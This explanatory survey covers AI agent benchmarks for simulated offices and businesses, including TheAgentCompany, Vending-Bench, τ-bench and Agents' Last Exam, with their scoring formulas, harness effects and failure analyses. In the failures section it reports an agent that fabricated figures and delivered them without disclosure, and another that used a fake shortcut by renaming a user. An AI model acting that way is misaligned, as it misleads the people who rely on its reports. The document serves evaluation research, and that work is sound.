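# Slow progress of AI agents on simulated workplaces and long-running simulated businesses

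## What the two kinds of benchmark test

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the job is over or something stops it. Since 2024, researchers have tested agents on two kinds of simulated work. An office benchmark gives the agent a list of separate jobs inside a simulated company, with files, office software and colleagues to message. One example is TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company. A business simulation gives the agent one small firm to run for weeks or months of simulated time, such as the vending machine business in Vending-Bench.

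Agents scored poorly or erratically on both simulated-workplace and simulated-business benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, and scores have risen since. These results are hard to interpret without knowing what the scores measure.

### An agent at work

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical office job for an agent. A software team is finishing a sprint, one of the short fixed periods in which it plans its work. The agent must find the unfinished items in the team's task tracker, move them to the next sprint and message the people responsible for them. It must then download the project's code, run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, upload a summary report, and revise the report after hearing from the project manager. The manager is a simulated colleague played by another language model, and the agent can reach it only through the company's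 chat.

A language model only turns one text into another, so a program called the harness, or scaffold, carries out its actions. At each step the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a tool call, which is text in a set format, such as a command to open a page of the task tracker. The harness carries out the command, adds the contents of the page to the record and calls the model again. Xu and colleagues count each call to the model as one step, and the sprint job takes tens of steps. *Building effective agents* (2024), by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, advises that an agent should check its progress at each step against what the environment returns, and warns that errors can compound.

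Researchers do not quite agree on whether "agent" includes the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the model and harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses it for the model and the way it is prompted, and treats the harness as the software around the agent. The difference does not matter in practice, because anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating a model and a harness working together (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, 2026). A benchmark table that lists only model names therefore omits the harnesses that helped produce the scores.

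The record of a job grows with every step, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The record of a short office job may fit in the window, but the record of a business that runs for months often does not. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) let each business run for up to 2,000 messages and in most experiments showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history.

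Dropping old text is the crudest way to fit a long record into the context window. A harness can also have the model summarise the record and continue from the summary, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) calls compaction. The summary may omit a detail that only later proves important. The agent can also keep a scratchpad, which is a set of notes stored outside the window that it can reread. In the sprint job, it might note which colleagues it has messaged so that it does not message them again once the chat has left the window. A scratchpad helps only if the agent records the right things and rereads them when needed.

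### Many separate tasks, or one long run

On an office benchmark, every task starts from a clean state. The designers divide each task into checkpoints, intermediate results that they score separately. The sprint job has eight points: two for moving the unfinished items, one for the messages, two for the code and its script, two for the report and one for acting on the manager's feedback. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the agent moves the items, sends the messages and downloads the code, but cannot get the script to work and never produces a report. It earns half the points but fails the task. The attempt counts as zero toward full completion, the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, but receives some credit in a partial score. A partial score is always at least as high as full completion, so a percentage from an office benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing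 which of the two it is.

A simulated-workplace benchmark tests an agent on many kinds of work. Xu and colleagues drew their tasks from software engineering, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. In one task, the agent fills in part of a tax form and asks the finance director about the ambiguous questions. In another, it builds a database server from source code. An agent might do well at one and very badly at the other. Everything is reset before each task, so mistakes in one don't affect the next.

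A business simulation has no such resets. The agent gets some starting money and has to repeatedly order stock by e-mail, restock a vending machine, set prices and pay a daily fee. Backlund and Petersson made each chore easy so that they could isolate long-term coherence, meaning the ability to keep to a goal, and to a correct picture of the situation, over a very long run. They scored the result in money, so there is no pass mark or natural maximum.

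A business simulation differs from an office benchmark partly because its length gives an agent many more chances to make a serious mistake. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making one at each step. It will complete a 30-step office task without a serious mistake about 97% of the time (0.999 to the power of 30), but a 2,000-step business simulation only about 14% of the time. This weakness would barely affect its office results but would show up in most simulation runs. Real mistakes are not random and most are not serious, so these figures do not predict how any actual agent will perform. They do suggest that an agent will almost certainly make some mistakes over thousands of steps, and that its results will depend heavily on recovery, meaning whether it notices a mistake and returns to useful work. An agent that fails to recover may derail, meaning that it stops doing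 useful work for good, usually after misreading some event.

The two kinds of benchmark test the same abilities to different degrees. A forty-step office task requires some coherence, and running a vending machine requires some commercial skill. An agent that earns little money may have lost track of its deliveries, or it may have tracked them perfectly and set its prices too low. Only the record of the run shows which happened, so published excerpts from these records matter nearly as much as the scores.

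Business simulations also take a long time to repeat. One run of the first Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time, and Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs. One collapse in five runs changes the average a lot, whereas one bizarre failure barely changes an office benchmark's average over a hundred or more tasks. The spread between runs of a business simulation is therefore at least as informative as the average.

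### Three meanings of "long"

Researchers describe both designs as tests of "long-horizon" work, a phrase with several meanings. Chen and colleagues complain that the field conflates long tasks, large context windows and lasting memory. A model with a small window can get through a long task if its harness summarises well, and a model with an enormous window may still begin every session with no memory of the last. Task length alone can be measured in at least three ways.

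The number of steps is the most obvious measure of a task's length, but it is easy to misread. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) separates the smallest number of actions a task requires from the number an agent takes. A short task is still short when an agent spends 50 actions failing at the same simple sub-task. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a task of twenty operations that repeated failures stretch to eighty. They set no minimum number of steps for a long task and instead ask whether, across repeated interactions, the outcome materially depends on retaining information, managing dependencies between steps, or recovering.

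Simulated time is a poor measure of how much work an agent did, though it makes business simulations sound most impressive. In the first Vending-Bench, each use of a tool moved the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and one special tool skipped to the next morning. An agent could therefore pass a week in which it did nothing else with seven calls. Simulated time is more useful for showing how long the consequences of a decision take to arrive, since deliveries, sales and fees depend on the simulated date.

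The remaining measure is human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. News stories often present the figures from Kwa and West's organisation, METR, which evaluates AI models, as the time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this is incorrect, because the horizon measures how long the task takes a person, and the agent may need far less time or far more.

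These measures can give very different lengths for the same test. Backlund and Petersson had one person play their simulation through a chat window, with the same tools as the models. The person got through 67 simulated days in five hours. So a run can take many steps and cover a very long simulated period, yet amount to less than a day's work for a person. The sprint job has far fewer steps and essentially no simulated calendar. Its length in human hours is unknown because Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to measure professionals on their tasks.

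Task length in human hours does not measure how well an agent collaborates, which office benchmarks partly test. METR (2026) notes that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a horizon of several years could do a person's job independently or would still need a manager's usual feedback. The simulated colleagues in office benchmarks are a rough substitute for real ones, but the agent does have to ask them for things.

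### Why researchers built them

By 2024 language models did very well on short tests, but nobody could say with much confidence what that implied for work. Xu and colleagues describe a disagreement between people who claimed that AI might automate most human labour within a couple of years and sceptics who doubted that language models could reason at all or expected them to affect only a small minority of jobs. They blamed part of the disagreement on a lack of objective tests, since existing benchmarks either had little to do with paid work or covered a narrow slice of it, such as fixing software bugs. They therefore built a benchmark that simulates a whole workplace.

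Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, started from a similar puzzle. Models could match people with doctorates in many academic fields and beat most professional programmers in competitions, yet the expected "digital co-workers" had not appeared. They cited speculation by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the models lacked long-term coherence. They also cited METR's finding that models gained far less than people did from extra time on difficult AI research tasks. But failure on a difficult task doesn't show whether an agent lacked the ability or lost coherence over time. They therefore had agents run a simulated vending machine business, where every chore is easy and failure is less likely to come from a lack of ability at the individual chores. They also had a safety motive, because acquiring capital is a step in many hypothetical scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous.

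Schulman's remarks were more guarded than that summary. He made them in May 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* about his work leading post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Patel suggested that models were already very clever from one token to the next, but were held back by an inability to stay coherent for more than about five minutes. Schulman partly agreed. He said that most training data covered single steps, and that training models on longer projects "might go quite far". But he expected other deficits to remain, and said models had "various weaknesses besides long-term coherence", including trouble thinking hard and paying attention to what people asked of them. He also mentioned taste, handling ambiguity and the mundane problem of operating software made for humans. The models of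 the day might get stuck and lost, he said, while better ones would know how to get back on track without prompting.

### What a low score could mean

Schulman's answers already contain most of the competing explanations for the agents' later poor scores. Agents may have lacked particular skills, such as finding their way around a web page or getting an answer out of a colleague. If so, they should fail at those things in short tasks as well as long ones, and a better memory should help them little. Or they may have had the skills but lost track of what they were doing as a run went on, in which case the same agent should handle an order correctly in week one and bungle an identical order in week ten. Or they may have recovered poorly from mistakes. In that case the original mistakes would be ordinary ones, and the runs would go wrong because of what the agent did next.

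The last possibility is that the tests and harnesses were at fault. Anthropic's guide to evaluations warns that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. In one example, the instructions don't specify where to save a script, but the test checks for it in one particular place. Harnesses can cause similar problems. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) explains that harnesses are built on assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. Chen and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 papers and still list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's open measurement problems.

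The scores may have been low because the models lacked skill, lost track of what they were doing, or could not recover when something went wrong, or because the tests and harnesses held them back. The cause also affects how to interpret later improvement, since a model could make the same gain by learning to run a business or merely by being given a better notebook.

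## TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company

The sprint job is one of 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, which Xu and colleagues released in December 2024. The tasks are all set in an invented start-up of the same name that sells databases and AI software. The best agent completed 24% of them in the first version of the paper and 30% in the 2025 version. Newer agents have passed both figures, but the old results are still useful because two later studies reused the tasks and helped explain why agents failed them. Agents had much of their trouble with the office software's web pages.

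### The office and its staff

The agent works from a simulated laptop, a sealed-off Linux system with a web browser, a code editor and a command line. It can reach four internal websites. GitLab holds the company's code and technical wiki, ownCloud holds documents and spreadsheets, Plane is the task tracker, and RocketChat is the staff chat. These are open-source counterparts to GitHub, Google Drive, Jira and Slack. Xu and colleagues filled them with data from real software projects and material they wrote themselves. Anyone can install the sites and reset them to the same starting state, so a team can test a new model in the same environment years later.

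The company also has 17 invented human employees. Each has a written profile with a name, a role and usually a list of responsibilities. Sarah Johnson, for example, is the chief technology officer, and David Wong is the finance director. When the agent messages one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, writes the reply in character. Xu and colleagues used Claude for these replies whichever model they were testing, because it had given the best results in early trials. The agent's own entry in the staff list gives its role, responsibilities and project as "All".

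The main harness was OpenHands, which is open-source and lets the model run commands, execute Python code and operate a browser. The model receives a web page largely as text, as a structured list of its links, buttons and fields, and names the one to click or type into.

### Choosing and building the tasks

Xu and colleagues wanted the tasks to resemble economically important work, so they started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They roughly estimated the total value of the work in each occupation by multiplying the number of workers by the median salary. Software developers, financial managers, general and operations managers and registered nurses ranked high. They ruled out nursing and other physical work, and chose a software company as the setting because it can include most of the other high-ranking jobs.

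O*NET had less influence on the individual tasks. The authors drew some from its lists, some from their own experience of the jobs and some from brainstorming with language models, and they favoured tasks with a definite goal that a program could check. The final set has 69 tasks in software engineering and only 12 in finance, so the headline score depends much more on software work than on finance.

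Building the tasks took 20 computer science students, software engineers and project managers about 3,000 hours over two months, or some 17 hours per task. Each task's author had to provide screenshots showing that a correct solution earned full marks. Someone who had not written the tasks then checked whether each checkpoint's points matched its importance, and people completed every task to confirm that it was possible. These checks help catch broken tasks, but they are less likely to catch a grader that rejects a correct solution reached in an unexpected way.

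### From checkpoints to a score

In the tax form task, the agent has to complete one section of Form 6765, which US companies use to claim a tax credit for research. It takes the company's financial figures from a file on ownCloud and the research wages from a file on its own laptop, and it can look up the official instructions. Two of the 16 questions are ambiguous, so it must find David Wong on the chat and ask him about them. It then saves the completed form under a specified file name.

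The task is worth eight points, five for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for asking Wong. Simple programs grade most checkpoints in the benchmark, for example by testing whether a file exists or a server is running. For less clear-cut checkpoints, such as the conversation with Wong, a language model (again Claude 3.5 Sonnet) grades the work against written criteria or a reference answer.

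The partial score combines the points with full completion:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ total points) + 0.5 × full completion

For a single task, full completion is either 1 or 0. An agent that earns 2 points out of 4 has a partial score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.25. On the tax form, an agent that guessed the ambiguous answers correctly without asking Wong would earn five of the eight points and score 0.31. If it had also asked him, it would score 1. A failed task always scores below 0.5 because Xu and colleagues wanted to strongly reward finishing.

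### Scores in 2024 and 2025

The first version of the paper covered ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by a wide margin, and the weakest model, Qwen 2 72B, completed two tasks. The 2025 version, published as *TheAgentCompany* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, added newer models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | OpenHands version | Tasks completed (of 175) | Full completion | Partial score |
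|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28.1 | 53 | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.28.1 | 46 | 26.3% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.14.2 | 42 | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14.2 | 20 | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.14.2 | 15 | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.14.2 | 13 | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The improvement from 24% to 30% amounts to 11 more tasks, and some of it may not come from the model. The newer models ran in a later version of OpenHands, and the published results include no model that ran in both versions. The harness can matter a good deal, since GPT-4o completed only seven tasks when paired with a second model, o3-mini, in a different harness.

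The formula for the partial score can also be used to work out how close the agents came to finishing the tasks they failed. An agent's average share of the points is twice its partial score minus its full completion rate, or about 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2 × 34.4 − 24.0). It earned all the points on the 24% of tasks it completed, so it must have averaged about 27% on the others. The same calculation gives 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some failures may have been near misses, but on average the agents were far from finishing the tasks they failed.

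Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 29 steps and $6.34 per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 27 steps and $4.20. These costs assume that the developer charges full price every time the model rereads the record of its work, so a user with a discount for repeated text would pay less. More steps did not mean more progress. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 40, partly because it sometimes got stuck in a loop or browsed the websites aimlessly. GPT-4o averaged only 15, and Xu and colleagues had the impression that it was better at giving up early on tasks it could not do.

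### Easy and hard parts of the office

The results varied a lot by type of job.

| Type of job | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 21 (30%) | 26 (38%) |
| Project management | 28 | 10 (36%) | 11 (39%) |
| Human resources | 29 | 7 (24%) | 10 (34%) |
| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| Administration | 15 | 0 (0%) | 2 (13%) |
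| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

One more success in finance would double either model's score there, so the small categories are not worth ranking against each other. But across data science, administration and finance combined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only three of 41 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro five, far below their success rates in software engineering. The mix of jobs therefore noticeably affects the overall score. If all seven categories counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's full completion rate would be about 23% instead of 30%.

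Xu and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the websites they require, with some tasks counted under more than one. The models did by far the worst on tasks that required ownCloud. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 10% of these 70 tasks and 33% of the others. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13% and 42%. Seven of the ten models in the first version failed every ownCloud task. Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to the complicated pages of web-based office software.

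The paper also concludes from low scores on the 79 RocketChat tasks that the models needed to get better at communicating, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 22% of the tasks that required chat and 26% of the others, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap was only about two percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the tasks with chat than on those without. Many chat tasks also involve other websites, so even the small gaps may have little to do with communication.

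The sample conversations in the paper's appendix are fairly competent too. In one, the agent has to arrange a meeting between two colleagues, one free on Wednesday and Thursday and the other only on Thursday. It goes back and forth between them, proposes Thursday at 10:30 and gets both to confirm. In another, it works out that a department's equipment requests exceed the budget and negotiates a smaller order. These are hand-picked examples, so they show only what the agents could do at their best.

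### The training-data explanation

The pattern across jobs is surprising, because most people would find it easier to fill in a spreadsheet than to build a database server. Xu and colleagues suggest that the pattern is partly due to how companies develop language models. Well-known coding benchmarks encourage developers to work on programming, and there is plenty of public material about software to train on. Companies keep their administrative and financial work private, so models have trained on less of it. Their results give this hypothesis only weak support.

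The results don't quite fit this explanation. Companies also keep project plans and personnel files private, yet both models in the table did slightly better at project management than at software engineering, and not much worse at human resources. Data science is largely programming, with plenty of public examples, but each model completed only two of the 14 data science tasks.

The types of job also differ in the software they need. Administrative and finance tasks often involve spreadsheets or scanned documents, and the company stores its documents on ownCloud, where the agents did badly. The agents may have failed these tasks because of ownCloud rather than the subject. Comparing finance tasks with software tasks that also need ownCloud would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues report the results by job and by website separately.

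In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested how much using a browser affected agents' performance. They adapted the same 175 tasks so that an agent could do them with direct tools, which are single commands for actions such as sending a chat message or downloading a file. They ran six models both with the browser and with a short list of the tools each task needed. The average partial score was about 14 points higher with the tools, and OpenAI's o3 completed 41% of the tasks, up from 23% with the browser.

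Each model had the same training in both conditions, so a lack of exposure to office work cannot explain this difference. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues supplied only 11 tools for ownCloud, covering basic operations such as uploading and downloading, and these were enough for all the tasks. The tasks therefore did not require the web-based office software that had stopped so many agents. Agents often downloaded a spreadsheet and edited it with Python instead.

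The 14 points probably overstate the harm done by the browser, because a short list of the right tools also hints at how to do the task. When the agents had to search for tools among more than 18,000, the average gain was only about five points. GPT-5, which had already completed 40% of the tasks with the browser, gained little from direct tools in either case. Even with the right tools, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.1, completed only 48% of the tasks, so the browser was clearly not the only obstacle.

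A smaller study, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), looked at whether agents had the skills to do the work. It compared them with people on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TheAgentCompany. In one data analysis task, the commercial agent Manus got stuck finding the files, even after Wang and colleagues gave it a description of how a person had done the task. When a person collected the files for it, it did the analysis correctly, so it apparently had the necessary skills already. Some of the OpenHands agents also stalled in the file store on data analysis and administrative tasks, before they could attempt the main work.

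On another task, by contrast, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It failed on its own but succeeded after Wang and colleagues showed it the human procedure, which was to open the bills one at a time, extract the figures from each and combine them at the end. This agent seems to have lacked the everyday know-how that Xu and colleagues think is missing from the training data. Each demonstration covers only one task, so together they show that both problems exist but not which is more common.

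Training data could also contribute less directly, if models struggle with office websites because they saw few examples of people using them. That explanation is separate from the one about private financial work and would call for a different remedy. On the evidence so far, poor access to the files and websites explains part of the gap between jobs, but the effect of private data is still a guess.

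### What the failures looked like

Xu and colleagues describe several mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. The simplest was failing to close a pop-up that ownCloud sometimes shows to suggest downloading its mobile app. A person would click the cross in the corner, but the agents got stuck there on many tasks. Downloading a file means clicking through several more pop-ups, and an agent can go wrong at any of them.

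In another task, the agent had to introduce itself to people at the company. It asked a simulated engineer called Alex whom it should meet next, and Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, describing her as a member of the frontend team. The agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. Xu and colleagues call this a lack of social skills. It could equally be a failure to check whether the job was done, since the agent had asked a sensible question and received a clear answer. Xu and colleagues do not mention that Alex was wrong about Chen Xinyi, who is the human resources manager on the company's staff list. The agent could still have messaged her by name, but the mistake shows that a simulated colleague can invent facts about the company.

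A third agent needed to ask a particular person some questions but couldn't find them on RocketChat, so it gave another user that person's name. Xu and colleagues describe this as the agent deceiving itself with a fake shortcut. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the task with the bills. An agent that couldn't read the pictures made up plausible figures and delivered them in a spreadsheet without saying they were invented. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this if it rewards an agent for producing an output without checking the intermediate steps.

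Other mistakes were more mundane. One agent had to write its answers to answer.docx, but it put plain text in the file instead of creating a Microsoft Word document.

A lack of particular skills, or of care in checking the result, fits most of these examples better than a loss of long-term coherence does. An agent can meet a pop-up in its first few steps, and following up the last message it received takes little memory. The paper's abstract concludes that difficult long-horizon tasks were beyond the agents of the time. The tasks may well have been too long for them, but these examples don't show that. Xu and colleagues chose the examples because they were common or interesting and don't say how often each kind occurred, so they may not be typical.

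Esfandiarpoor and colleagues did count some failures, which look more like an agent losing track of its instructions. They examined 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when it had the right tools from the start but failed when it had to search for them. In half of the tasks, the agent found the right tools but neglected part of its instructions. For instance, when told to delete all the company's code repositories, it deleted only some of them. In another third, it was misled by a tool that looked relevant, such as one that posts to a channel when the task called for a private message. The search itself was seldom the problem, but they suspect that the extra text from the searches made the model worse at following instructions. If so, a model can start to lose track of its instructions after about twenty steps, the average number GPT-4.1 took.

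### Limits of the scores

The benchmark has no human score to compare with the agents' results. Xu and colleagues say only that a task can take a person from ten minutes to several hours. A person new to the company would presumably make some mistakes too, so even a human employee may not score 100%.

Wang and colleagues partly fill this gap. They hired three people with relevant experience for each of their 16 tasks, and found that the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. The agents took 88% less time on the tasks that both completed. However, the people could use any software they wanted, including AI tools, which they used in about a quarter of their work. They also did not have to read web pages as lists of buttons. The difference in success rates therefore reflects the agents' more limited tools as well as any difference in skill.

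The simulated colleagues are another source of uncertainty, because one who gives wrong information could make a correct agent fail. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports on a similar problem in its customer service benchmark, where a language model plays the customer. Two annotators read 194 conversations and found only four (about 2%) in which the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent a correct agent from succeeding. A similar rate in TheAgentCompany would be far too low to explain failure rates of 70% or more, but the actual rate may be higher or lower because colleagues can make different errors from customers.

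Simulated colleagues can also be unpredictable without being wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents make things up, describes a run in TheAgentCompany in which Sarah Johnson unexpectedly replied to the agent with a question of her own, as real colleagues often do. Resetting the websites therefore does not guarantee that two agents will have the same conversation, and one may face an awkward question that the other does not.

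In the first set of results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models tested, but it also played the colleagues and graded the work that simple programs could not. A model might understand its own messages more easily or grade its own reports more favorably. Any advantage was probably small, because ordinary programs did most of the grading and Gemini 2.5 Pro later came first with Claude still playing the colleagues. The published scores are not enough to tell whether Claude completed an extra task or two as a result.

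Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that some of the ordinary programs search the agent's record for a particular web address to check that the agent opened the right file or page. An agent that obtained the same information in another way would miss the checkpoint and fail the whole task. This makes little difference to an agent that does everything in the browser, as intended in the original tasks. For agents with direct tools, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues had to rewrite some of these checks and remove others.

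The scores also do not measure what share of a real job an agent could do. Xu and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion because they wrote most of the tasks from their own knowledge of such workplaces and did not try to cover everything that any occupation involves. They also left out work that is hard to grade automatically, such as thinking of new products or designing a large system, so real work is probably harder than the benchmark in that respect.

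The office software is also simpler than much of what companies use. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added 17 tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, which is complicated enough that employees take courses in it. Ten required one specific action, such as deleting a resource, and the three best models each completed nine of them. The other seven, such as finding out why a web app had stopped loading, were closer to an engineer's normal work, and no model completed more than one. The agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault without checking, and when one solution failed they often did not try another.

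## Other simulated offices and the measurement of reliability

TheAgentCompany simulates only one company, with its own awkward software, so its low scores might not generalize to other office work. But agents also struggled on tests with other software and other kinds of work. On four such tests, released between 2024 and 2026, the best agents at first completed between 24% and 61% of the tasks.

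### Customers, records and real assignments

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a customer service job at an online shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. The airline's policy, for instance, requires the agent to refuse changes to the cheapest kind of ticket, though the agent can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. At the end of the conversation, a program checks whether the company's database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer any information they needed.

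Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on sales and service work in *CRMArena-Pro*. They used business software made by their employer, Salesforce, and filled it with records of two invented companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. The 19 task types include sending a support case to the right queue and spotting an invalid combination of products in a quote. In some runs the agent received the whole request in one message, and in others it had to get the details from a simulated user over several exchanges.

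In Wang, Han and colleagues' *OdysseyBench* (2025), the agent works with Word, Excel, PDF, e-mail and calendar files. Its instructions state only a general goal, and the details are scattered through a record of chats between a user and an assistant over at least five days. The record averages about 3,500 tokens in one half of the test and 5,200 in the other, or roughly five to ten pages, and most tasks take 3 to 15 steps. OdysseyBench therefore tests whether an agent can find scattered instructions more than whether it can keep working for days.

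*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses real assignments instead of a simulated office. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, in fields from finance to brain imaging. The agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant professional software and has up to five hours. In most cases, ordinary programs compare its work with a hidden reference solution. About a tenth of the 1,490 tasks are public.

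Three sources give more recent scores for τ-bench and Agents' Last Exam. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, published *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* provides independent results. Snorkel AI, one of the funders of Agents' Last Exam, runs a leaderboard for the test under the same name.

| Test | Best score at release | Best later score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, online shop (115 tasks) | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | about 85% on corrected shop, airline and telecoms tasks combined |
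| τ-bench, airline (50 tasks) | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | included in the figure above |
| τ-bench, bank (added in 2026) | about 25% (GPT-5.2) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| CRMArena-Pro, one message | 58% consumer, 54% business (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | – |
| CRMArena-Pro, several exchanges | 30% consumer (o1), 35% business (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – |
| OdysseyBench, adapted tasks (300) | 56% (o3, 2025) | – |
| OdysseyBench, new tasks (302) | 61% (o3, 2025) | – |
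| Agents' Last Exam, version 1 | 24% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 38% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1.1 | – | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The CRMArena-Pro and OdysseyBench scores come from models several generations old, and current agents would probably do better. The rise on τ-bench is large, but part of it may be due to corrections to the tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop and traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Sierra has since corrected many more faults, including wrong expected answers, after outside researchers audited the tasks.

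The two versions of Agents' Last Exam contain different sets of public tasks, so the rise from 24% to 47.5% overstates the agents' progress. Claude Opus 5.5, in the same harness and at the same effort setting, scored 38.2% on version 1 and 43.4% on version 1.1. On the version 1 leaderboard alone, scores still rose substantially, from 26.6% for GPT-5.5 to 38.2% for Opus 5.5. The harness also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of the tasks in the coding tool Cursor but only 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Among well-built harnesses, though, Sun and colleagues found that scores varied about three times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness.

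A low score on a new test is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. According to Snorkel AI, Agents' Last Exam runs leading agents on its tasks before release to calibrate their difficulty. If it selects tasks that current agents find hard, those agents will start with low scores.

### Partial credit on Agents' Last Exam

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a pass rate of 45.9% for the model Gemini 4 Carbon on the 122 public tasks, counting only full completions, and an average score of 77.4%, which includes partial credit.

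The tasks that Gemini 4 Carbon passed account for 45.9 points of that average. The other 31.5 points come from the 54.1% of tasks it failed, on which it earned an average of 58% of the marks (31.5 ÷ 54.1). In TheAgentCompany, the leading agents of 2024 and 2025 earned only about a quarter of the marks on the tasks they failed. The two tests award marks differently, but Gemini 4 Carbon clearly did a lot of the work on many of its failed tasks.

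Most of the graders in Agents' Last Exam first check a minimum condition. In a manufacturing task, for example, the agent plans a path for a cutting tool and scores zero if the path would cause a collision, however good the rest of its work. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurately the tool would cut the part. An average of 58% can therefore combine worthless results with nearly perfect ones, so it does not mean that a typical failed task was 58% finished.

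The gap between the two numbers also varies with difficulty. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 65% of the marks on the tasks it failed in the easiest group of version 1, and about 21% on those it failed in the hardest group. It passed six of the 38 hardest tasks, whereas no agent had passed more than one when the test came out.

The usefulness of a nearly finished task depends on how easily someone can find and correct what is wrong. A missing figure in a report may take a minute to add, but a wrong assumption early in a financial model can mean redoing everything after it. Neither the pass rate nor the average score measures this or shows whether the agent would succeed again.

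### The chance that every attempt succeeds

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That is reasonable if they can run every version of a program and keep one that works, but a customer service agent has only one chance with each customer.

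To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

pass^k for one task = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the n attempts)

For example, if an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, there are 28 ways to choose two of its successes and 45 ways to choose any two attempts. Its pass^2 on that task is 28 ÷ 45, or about 62%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. With k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate.

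In the online shop, GPT-4o had an average success rate of about 61% and a pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row, of just under 25%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, its pass^8 would be 0.61 to the power of 8, or about 2%.

The simple calculation is wrong because tasks differ in difficulty. Even if separate attempts at one task are independent, a success suggests that the task is easy for the agent, which makes another success more likely. Suppose an agent always completes a quarter of the tasks, completes half of them 60% of the time and completes the remaining quarter 20% of the time. Its average success rate is still 60%, but its pass^8 is about 26%. The tasks it always completes contribute 25 points and the others contribute less than one. Real tasks are not so neatly grouped. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at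 least 40 times on each shop task and found a wide range of success rates.

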